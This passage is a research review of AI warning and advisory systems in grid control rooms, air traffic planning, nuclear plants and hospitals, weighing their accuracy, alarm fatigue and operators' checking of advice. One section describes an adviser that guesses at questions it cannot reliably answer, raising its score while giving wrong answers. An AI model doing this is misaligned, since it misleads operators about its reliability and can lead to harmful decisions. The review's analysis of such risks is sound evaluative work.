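Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid alarm in 14 of 24 month-long runs with an agent that took no action, but in only 10 with a skilled agent. A better rule, which simulated the loss of a line in advance, raised these figures to 21 and 13. The skilled agent fixed many of the overloads itself, so the rule wasted its budget on problems already being handled, and the remaining blackouts had more complicated causes. The winning agent avoided some of this waste by raising an alarm only after failing to find a series of up to four actions that would clear the overload. As agents improve, the overloads they still can't fix will probably be harder to predict from simple signs, so their alarms will have to improve too.

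No operator received any of these alarms. The budget also refilled at the same rate whether the alarms were right or wrong, although the paper describes trust as growing after relevant warnings and shrinking after irrelevant ones. Restoring the budget used by a correct alarm would be more realistic. In a live control room, a strict budget would be dangerous, because a second emergency might come while the system was still barred from warning. It makes more sense to use the budget when training and comparing agents, and to let urgent alarms through in operation.

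### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT's GridOptions tool recommends ways to prevent overloads, and operators decide whether to use them. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that operators can redirect power by changing the connections inside substations, which costs almost nothing. But there are so many possible combinations that operators know only a few good ones. The first version covered nine substations in a part of the Dutch grid where new solar parks were straining the lines.

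The tool runs the evening before the day it plans for. It uses a fast approximation to calculate the flows for every relevant configuration, including what would happen if any single element failed. It keeps the configurations that stay within limits the longest and plans routes through them for the day. Overloads and switching actions both count against a route, and the tool finds the best routes under many different weightings of the two. It groups similar routes and keeps about 20 to 30. TenneT's regular simulator then recalculates the flows for these, and the operator sees a table with the risky hours in yellow or red.

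The developers call this AI, but the first version uses search and optimisation. Machine learning might be used later to speed it up. Its advice is therefore easier to check than a language model's, because the operator can look up the predicted load on each line.

Relatively simple plans often reduced the calculated load on congested lines by 10% to 20%. This is the reduction possible if the forecasts were right, not a measurement of how much congestion fell after operators began using the tool.

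In the first deployment, TenneT used the tool to test a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. It did not give operators new plans every day because the full calculation took too long and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. The developers updated the list less often, for example monthly, after going through new plans with the operators. Like the attention budget, this limits the demands on operators. They miss some better plans but already understand the ones they receive, which seems a good trade for a new tool.

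In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight of its users, all senior operators. Each did 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, though four needed some help. They averaged 69 out of 100 on a questionnaire about trust and acceptance. They had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on AI, but thought it could help their work.

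Three of the operators also rated usability at an average of 92 out of 100 and workload at zero. The researchers had chosen two of the three because those two had done very well on the earlier tasks. The zero workload rating also suggests that the test did not resemble a difficult shift. TenneT employees co-wrote the study and acknowledge that the results might differ under stress.

They also acknowledge that the test included no poor advice, so it can't show whether operators would notice it. Some operators skipped the drawing that showed which switches to change because they already knew. That is sensible with a familiar plan, but the habit could lead an operator to miss a change in an updated plan. Adding a few flawed plans to the next test would show how often this happens.

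Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) point out in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that GridOptions still gives advice in only one direction. They watched operators at work and found that forecasts become more certain as an event approaches, but operators have less time left to act. They propose letting operators narrow the search themselves. After a sudden outage, for instance, an operator could limit it to one region and a calculation time of under five minutes. They have not yet tested this design.

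*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to judge whether such advice would arrive in time. Every decision has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and the switching takes 4. The operator has 11 minutes to decide. If the tool takes 5 minutes to calculate, 6 remain for checking the result. On the evening before, by contrast, TenneT's operators can wait an hour for an answer.

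### The FAA's SMART tool

The FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) is also a planning tool. It began limited operation on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington, D.C., where the Potomac collision happened the year before. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity, and it suggests changes to schedules and routes. Air Space Intelligence is building it under a 12-year, $875 million contract, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*.

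SMART's recommendations go to the FAA staff who manage the flow of traffic, not to the controllers who keep aircraft apart. FAA staff review each one, and the leaders of local facilities can accept or reject its scheduling suggestions. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* notes that SMART is meant to reduce delays rather than improve safety. It therefore does not replace the conflict alert and would not have warned anyone of the collision.

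It could still affect safety indirectly. A reroute around one crowded airport may send more aircraft through another controller's airspace, and the NTSB blamed workload for part of what went wrong in the Washington tower. A planning error of this kind would develop slowly, so people would have time to correct it if someone was looking for it.

On 9 October, a group of House lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the tool, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*. They wanted to see the safety evaluations, including how SMART would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage, and to know who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident. They also said some frontline safety staff had learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. The following week, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office,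 which audits federal agencies, to investigate. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that they feared SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

The complaint about short notice is strong, because staff can't review recommendations properly if they don't know how the tool works. The worry about hallucination seems less relevant, because the FAA describes SMART's AI as predictive, and inventing facts is mainly a fault of models that generate text. A forecasting tool is more likely to misjudge a storm or an airport's capacity.

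The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not comment on its effect on controllers. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) describes the union as distancing itself from the tool.

According to a letter from 24 House Democrats, the FAA extended its SMART tool to all 22 of the country's en route centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports on a hearing held on 1 December. Bedford, the FAA administrator, said the agency was still validating the tool with airlines, which use it to find better routes for the flight plans they submit. He said the FAA had expanded the tests because airlines and others wanted to try routes outside the Washington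 area. He added that SMART runs separately from controllers' systems and that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project. When a lawmaker asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none. Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, said aviation unions were contradicting the FAA's assurances that nothing had changed for controllers.

The FAA is using SMART across the country but has not yet published evidence that it works. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports the agency's example of a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. Bedford also told lawmakers that SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around a storm that forced 19 to divert. One flight and a storm that SMART did not handle are weak evidence of its average effect. The FAA could learn much more by withholding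 the recommendations on some randomly chosen days and comparing delays, diversions and controllers' workload. Withholding them for a day should be safe because the tool is meant to improve efficiency.

### Separating detection from explanation in nuclear plants

SMART and GridOptions forecast conditions, and their users can later compare the forecasts with what happened. In an emergency, a nuclear operator has to know what is wrong now, and researchers disagree about how much of the diagnosis a language model should do.

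In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024), Dave, Nguyen and Vilim of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States gave the diagnosis to a separate tool called PRO-AID. PRO-AID contains equations that the sensor readings must satisfy if the plant is healthy. In a heat exchanger, for example, the heat that the hot fluid loses must match the heat that the cold fluid gains. The difference between the two sides of an equation, called a residual, should be close to zero. Each equation uses particular sensors and components, so a fault disturbs some residuals but not others, and PRO-AID identifies the fault from this pattern.

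The researchers tested the system on a loop of liquid sodium. Staff deliberately added 10 °C to the reading of one temperature sensor, and about a minute later five residuals moved away from zero. Of the nine possible faults, only the correct one matched the pattern. The delay came from a statistical test that keeps ordinary noise from triggering a diagnosis.

The researchers then gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, PRO-AID's findings and a description of how the sensors, equations and faults were connected. An operator could ask which fault PRO-AID had found, which readings supported that diagnosis and why it had ruled out other faults. GPT-4 answered these questions correctly in the demonstration.

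The operator could also ask GPT-4 to interpret statistics on a sensor's past readings, in which case the model made its own diagnosis. It correctly flagged the faulty sensor, citing a sudden rise in the average and spread of its readings. For a healthy sensor, it wrote that the readings were becoming less consistent over time, and then concluded that the sensor was working normally. The conclusion was right, but the explanation gives an operator little reason to believe it.

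Argonne National Laboratory now also uses an image-reading model to convert a plant's drawings into the description that PRO-AID needs. This saves a lot of work, but if the model misreads a drawing, the equations may not match the actual plant. Someone should check the description once before the system goes into use, while there is plenty of time.

Argonne reports using PRO-AID in studies with nuclear plant operators on a full-scale simulator, and with equipment data from two US utilities. This is much stronger evidence about the diagnostic tool than a test with one altered thermometer, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4's explanations helped operators make better decisions.

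In other designs, the language model does the diagnosing. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a ChatGPT model receives live readings from a test rig and predictions from a computer model of the rig. The sample questions include a request to analyse the temperatures and advise whether it is safe to increase reactor power. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes the university's AROMA-GPT as a language model agent for "safely supervising and controlling" advanced reactors. If it does control them, it is not a warning-only system.

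Keeping diagnosis separate from the language model lets engineers count PRO-AID's hits and false alarms without interpreting any sentences, and updating the language model doesn't change when the system warns. If the explanation is confusing, the operator still has the fault and the list of failed equations. But a physics model is limited to what its equations and sensors cover. A language model given the maintenance log might suggest that a reading is odd because someone is working on the valve, which is useful as long as the operator treats the suggestion as something to check.

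Bye (2026), of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's Halden research project, suggests in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that where an AI runs in parallel with conventional systems, the claim that the plant is safe can rest on the conventional systems. A rule or a physics calculation can then confirm or contradict the AI's output. He notes that AI engineers may be satisfied with 94% correct answers (60,000 errors per million), while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

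That comparison is a decisive reason not to make the plant's safety depend on the adviser's answers. It is a weaker argument against offering advice at all, because operators also make mistakes far more often than once in a million decisions. An adviser that is right 94% of the time could help them if they catch enough of its errors, and the automatic shutdown system works whether or not they do.

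*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) proposes a display to help operators catch errors. It offers several possible diagnoses with confidence levels, the readings behind them, and the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically. It also indicates whether a sensor may be faulty, which the operators at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven needed to know about their valve indications. But the screen first shows only the most likely diagnosis, in a yellow panel, and the operator has to select it to see the alternatives, which a hurried operator may never do. The paper covers only the design, so a test with operators should record how often they open the list.

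### A simulator study of NuHF-Claw

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Tsinghua University in China that monitors both the operator and the plant. A neural network identifies the event from plant data, and another program finds the steps that the written procedure requires on the control screens. A simulation of human thinking estimates how long those steps will take, and a language model helps estimate how likely the operator is to make a mistake. The system combines the two estimates into a single measure of risk.

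If the risk is low, NuHF-Claw may help the operator navigate the screens. If it is high, the system can only explain the risk and suggest actions, which the operator has to approve. This keeps the operator in charge, but operator overload raises the estimated risk, so the system asks for approval when the operator is least able to consider it. The pilots and controllers in earlier cases had the same difficulty. A better response to overload might be to call a colleague or postpone minor tasks.

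The researchers tested the system on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. The participants were three graduate students in nuclear science (two master's and one doctoral), although a later passage in the paper mentions six participants. Each spent 20 to 40 minutes on reactor shutdown procedures, with a reward for finishing quickly. The researchers report that the predicted times closely matched the recorded ones, and that the predicted workload agreed with questionnaires the participants completed afterwards.

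The study tested NuHF-Claw's predictions. It did not compare people who had the system's advice with people who didn't, so it provides no evidence that the advice prevents errors. The students used a paper checklist that eliminated skipped steps, so the test left out one important kind of error. The language model could take up to 150 seconds to assess a complex situation, which may be fast enough for a planned shutdown but is too slow for an alarm flood like the one at Three Mile Island.

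### Guessing, and the time it takes to check

An operator can't judge a language model's answer by how well it reads, because a wrong explanation can be as fluent as a right one. The model may also guess. Suppose an operator asks 100 questions and the adviser can reliably answer 80. If it guesses at the other 20 and gets 5 right, it scores 85% but gives 15 wrong answers. An adviser that declines to answer those 20 scores only 80% but gives no wrong answers. Anyone choosing an adviser for a control room should therefore check how often it is wrong as well as how often it is right.

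Marot and colleagues distinguish between an adviser that attaches a confidence level to every suggestion and one that warns the user when its confidence is low. The warning is more helpful to a busy operator, who may stop reading a number that appears every time. But it requires the adviser to predict its own failures, and the best agent in their competition warned in time before only five of eight blackouts. Language models also have trouble predicting when their guesses will be wrong. It is safer for another system, such as PRO-AID's equations, to check them.

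Whether an operator should check advice before acting depends on the chance p that the advice is wrong, the harm L of acting on wrong advice, and the harm D of the delay. If checking reliably catches errors, it is worthwhile when pL > D. If 6% of the advice is wrong, checking is worthwhile when acting on wrong advice would do more than about 17 times as much harm as the delay. Acting on a wrong diagnosis in a nuclear plant can easily do that much harm, but a grid operator with a minute left before a line disconnects may do better to act at once.

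Checking advice also takes time, so advice saves time only if the operator can check it faster than they could diagnose the problem themselves. GPT-4's answer about the sodium loop named five sensors. If looking up each one takes 20 seconds, checking them all takes 100 seconds, during which the operators at Milford Haven would have received about 40 more alarms. A message that names one suspect sensor and the readings that contradict it is quicker to check than a paragraph about the general state of the plant. Giving the advice early, as GridOptions does, leaves more time to check it.

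Nobody has measured these checking times for the nuclear advisers, and ordinary use would produce few wrong answers to learn from. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea: a language model might mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. This would be reckless in a working plant, because an operator might follow the bad advice or learn to ignore the good, but it would be a good experiment on a training simulator. The trainers would know which advice was wrong, so they could measure how often and how quickly crews caught it.

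## Hospital risk scores that alert clinicians

Emergencies in control rooms are rare, so hardly anyone has tested an AI adviser during a real one. Hospitals provide much more evidence. A large hospital treats tens of thousands of patients a year and records their outcomes, so researchers can check thousands of warnings against them. Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, but early sepsis can look like many milder illnesses.

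### From the patient's record to the alert

One of the most common sepsis alerts in the US comes from Epic Systems, whose software hospitals use to keep patient records. Every 15 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model calculates a score from 0 to 100 using the latest information in a patient's record. The current version uses 66 features of the record, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). Each health system chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score rises above it, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment for sepsis.

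The hospital also decides who receives the alert and how soon it can repeat. A nurse can often reach the bedside first, but a doctor usually has to order antibiotics. Whoever responds examines the patient, perhaps asks for blood tests, and either starts treatment or decides something else explains the score.

A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 doesn't necessarily mean a 30% chance of sepsis. Before a hospital can use the score in the threshold rule, it has to find out what share of its own past patients with each score developed sepsis.

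Researchers who test such a model need a rule for deciding who had sepsis and when. They usually look for worsening organ function around the time a clinician suspected an infection, and they infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and cultures (tests that try to grow bacteria from blood or other fluids). If nobody noticed or treated a patient's sepsis, the patient doesn't count as a case, so researchers don't count it as an error if the model missed it too.

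### The first Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

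Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that, at the usual alert settings, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Out of 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would flag about 190 patients, of whom 23 would have sepsis, and miss the other 47 cases. Clinicians would have to examine about eight flagged patients for each true case.

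The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the university's researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients.

Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so they learn nothing new from an alert that relies on the order. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% when limited to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when limited to data from before they ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably AUCs, since the same article says the model missed two-thirds of cases. If so, the model was barely better than chance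 before clinicians ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have helped most. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

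Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a common test for sepsis (a culture or a lactate test).

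| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| High scores per score followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

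The most practical result is that a hospital can't adopt another hospital's alert threshold without testing it on its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have had many more false alarms.

The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour of a visit, because the model is unreliable during that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it gives a usable warning in about 42% of all cases.

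The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high because the alerts were live. An alert can lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help to classify the patient as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that sepsis rates did not rise after the switch to the new model, which suggests that this effect was small.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

The figure of 13% to 26% counts each patient once, however many times the score crosses the threshold, but nurses have to deal with every repeat alert. Tuttle and colleagues compared counting by patient with counting by alert in 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. They used the unadjusted version of the model with Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, and ran it silently so that it couldn't influence treatment.

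The model detected 62% of sepsis cases and gave about 6 false alerts for each true one when results were counted by patient. When the researchers instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers usually measure performance by patient. For patients who developed sepsis, they take the highest risk score in the hours just before it began, which leaves out earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, so their scores have less time to cross the threshold. Counting by alert is closer to what staff experience, but it can be too harsh, because an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false even if it prompted a useful examination.

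Under the threshold rule, 24 false alerts for each true one are acceptable if a true alert does more than 24 times as much good as a false one does harm. That seems possible for a disease that kills many of its victims, if staff spend only a minute checking the patient after a false alert and lose little trust in the system.

Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts, having found that a simulated eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts, though it couldn't make the remaining ones more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an early alert, and the mute then hid later alerts closer to onset.

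Muting an alert for a fixed period therefore looks risky, even if the strict eight-hour scoring exaggerates the harm. A better design would let the alert return early if the patient's score kept rising, like the snooze function that researchers proposed for air traffic conflict alerts.

Error rates also varied with age. In the Boston data, a threshold of 25 flagged about 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, but less than 1% of those under 34. It caught 67% of sepsis cases in the older group and only 35% in the younger one. Clinicians treating older patients would have good reason to find the alerts tiresome, while those treating young adults could easily put too much trust in the absence of an alert.

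### TREWS and the value of a quick response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, requires more input from the clinician. An alert leads to a page in the patient's record where the clinician confirms or dismisses sepsis. After feedback from staff, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. The system also accounts for other illnesses that can produce the same readings.

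According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts during 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals over two years, or about one alert for every 15 visits. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

This is a far better response than the 13% of Epic alerts that staff acknowledged at one health system. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, though it accepts that the two systems differ in several other ways. Accuracy is probably another reason, since people in laboratory studies also responded faster when more of the warnings were true. But clinicians confirmed 38% of TREWS alerts partly because the system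 waits for signs of organ damage, which makes it right more often but delays its warnings. They also made that judgement after seeing the alert, which may have swayed them.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied whether a quick response to an alert was linked to survival. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered the 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest.

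Nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so something else may have caused both the quick response and the better survival. In the following invented example, the speed of the response has no effect on anyone's chance of dying:

| | Patients | Confirmed promptly | Death rate | Deaths, prompt | Deaths, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards | 1,000 | 800 | 12% | 96 | 24 |
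| Overstretched wards | 1,000 | 400 | 20% | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,200 | 16% | 176 of 1,200 (14.7%) | 144 of 800 (18.0%) |

The prompt group still does 3.3 points better, only because more of its patients were on wards that gave better care in general. Adjusting for severity of illness would not remove this difference, since patients on both kinds of ward could be equally ill. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because clinicians may hurry to the patients who look worst and are most likely to die, which would hide some of the benefit of a quick response.

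Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the comparison also can't show how many would have died without one. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is too strong. Measuring the alert's effect requires a group of similar patients without it, preferably chosen at random.

### Randomised trials

The largest such comparison tested a different kind of warning, the CONCERN early warning system. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change much, and they check on the patient more often. CONCERN detects this in their records. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that a model uses the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments to produce an hourly risk score. The care team sees the score as green, yellow or red.

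Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems either to show the score or to continue with usual care. Assigning whole units made sense because a nurse who has learned from one patient's score can't forget it when treating the next. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in the units with the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Liu, writing for the medical site JournalFeed, reports a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death at any given moment. Hospital stays were also shorter.

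If the score saved lives, it did so by changing what staff did. The best clue is that patients in units with the score were about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed such transfers among the bad outcomes the score was supposed to reduce. But since fewer patients died, the increase looks more like doctors acting earlier on patients who needed intensive care.

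This trial is the strongest evidence that a warning-only system in hospitals can save lives, but the effect is surprisingly large for a coloured label. Staff knew whether their unit had the score, and with only 74 units, chance differences between them could matter despite the very large number of patients. Another trial in other hospitals would be worthwhile.

Like the first Epic model, CONCERN draws on what clinicians already suspect. This was the Epic model's main flaw, because a doctor learns nothing from an alert based on the doctor's own antibiotic order. It is useful in CONCERN, because a doctor can learn a lot from a score that reveals a nurse's worry. Whether a warning is informative therefore depends on who receives it. However, CONCERN could make patients look safer than they are if an overworked nurse checks on them less often.

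Trials of sepsis alerts have been smaller. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of the 11 studies it reviewed measured effects on patients or their care as well as accuracy. One of the three, a trial at a Thai hospital, randomised groups of patients. With the alert, 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. The median wait was already short without the alert, at 50 minutes, so the hospital had little room to improve. With the alert, it was 46 minutes.

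In another randomised trial, at one emergency department, an alert appeared in the patient's record and a message went to a pharmacist at the same time. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the median time to antibiotics among 598 sepsis patients fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The median number of days spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The trial can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the pharmacist, who could get the drug ready while the doctor was busy.

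Both trials show that alerts changed what staff did. But their published comparisons cover only patients who turned out to have sepsis, so they leave out the harms of false alerts, such as unnecessary antibiotics and time taken from other patients.

### Dismissed medication alerts

Doctors see many more warnings about prescriptions than about sepsis. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results, and warns of possible problems. The doctor can change the order or override the warning.

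*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers who later examined the cases judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides to be appropriate. Some of that range reflects the kind of alert. For drug allergies, at least 63% of overrides were appropriate in every study, while for drug interactions the figure ranged from 0% to 95%. An override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether doctors are ignoring good advice or rejecting bad advice.

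*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 would have been right more than 90% of the time. The researchers had deliberately picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts among all alerts was probably higher.

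The opposite happened with warnings about drugs that can endanger patients with weak kidneys. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78% of 4,120 such alerts. Reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 55% of these alerts (0.78 × 0.71).

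Doctors who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%. The difference could be due to alarm fatigue, or the doctors who received more alerts could be specialists who know when the rule doesn't apply. The reviews support alarm fatigue, at least weakly, because the doctors who overrode the most alerts were right slightly less often than their colleagues.

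A hospital can make overriding harder by requiring a written reason or a second person's approval. The two studies suggest when this would be worthwhile. If a pharmacist had to approve each override, then for every 100 overrides of kidney alerts, the rule would delay about 29 sound prescriptions and give the pharmacist a chance to stop 71 doubtful ones. If only 7 in 100 alerts were relevant, the rule could delay 93 sound prescriptions to stop at most 7 doubtful ones, and some of those delays could harm patients. Hospitals should first remove the irrelevant alerts, then require approval only for the few that are usually right and warn of serious harm.

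A written reason takes less time but is a weaker check, because the person who made the decision also defends it. A doctor in a hurry can type anything the box accepts. In laboratory experiments, personal accountability reduced errors but instructions to verify did not, so a written reason is more likely to improve decisions if doctors know that a colleague will read it and may ask about it.

Hospitals can also use doctors' written reasons for overrides to improve the alerts. Most of the justified overrides in the kidney study involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in the patient's kidney function. If doctors kept recording that reason, the hospital could require a second abnormal test before alerting them about the less dangerous drugs.

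### Polyp detection without the AI

Doctors who work with a warning system for months may get worse at spotting the danger themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the camera's video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether to remove it.

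Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI software was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the full figures.

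A loss of six points is serious, because doctors who find fewer adenomas have more patients who later develop bowel cancer. But the study compared two periods that may have differed in more than the software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the season or workload may have affected detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early signal, and it found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

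Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
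|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high after doctors started using the AI as before. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding figure for polyps was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Norwegian data are therefore evidence against a lasting drop in detection as large as the Polish one, though both studies are consistent with a smaller drop.

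The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. A doctor who expects the box on one day may search the screen less actively on the next, and an earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The Norwegian count also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss.

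The worry for trainees is that they may never acquire the skill. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with the software did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. But the study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

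Even a temporary drop in unaided detection would matter to a clinic that has the software in only some rooms. If doctors found adenomas in six fewer of every 100 unaided examinations and six more of every 100 aided ones, the clinic would have to use the software in more than half of all examinations to see a net gain. It could avoid this problem by putting the software in every room, but its doctors would then be least prepared to work without it if it failed.

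## A language model that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenya

The clinic network Penda Health built AI Consult around OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. AI Consult reviews every stage of a visit, from the patient's history to the prescription, and writes its warnings in sentences, whereas each of the hospital scores predicts one kind of danger. Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe without a doctor and often have no senior colleague to ask.

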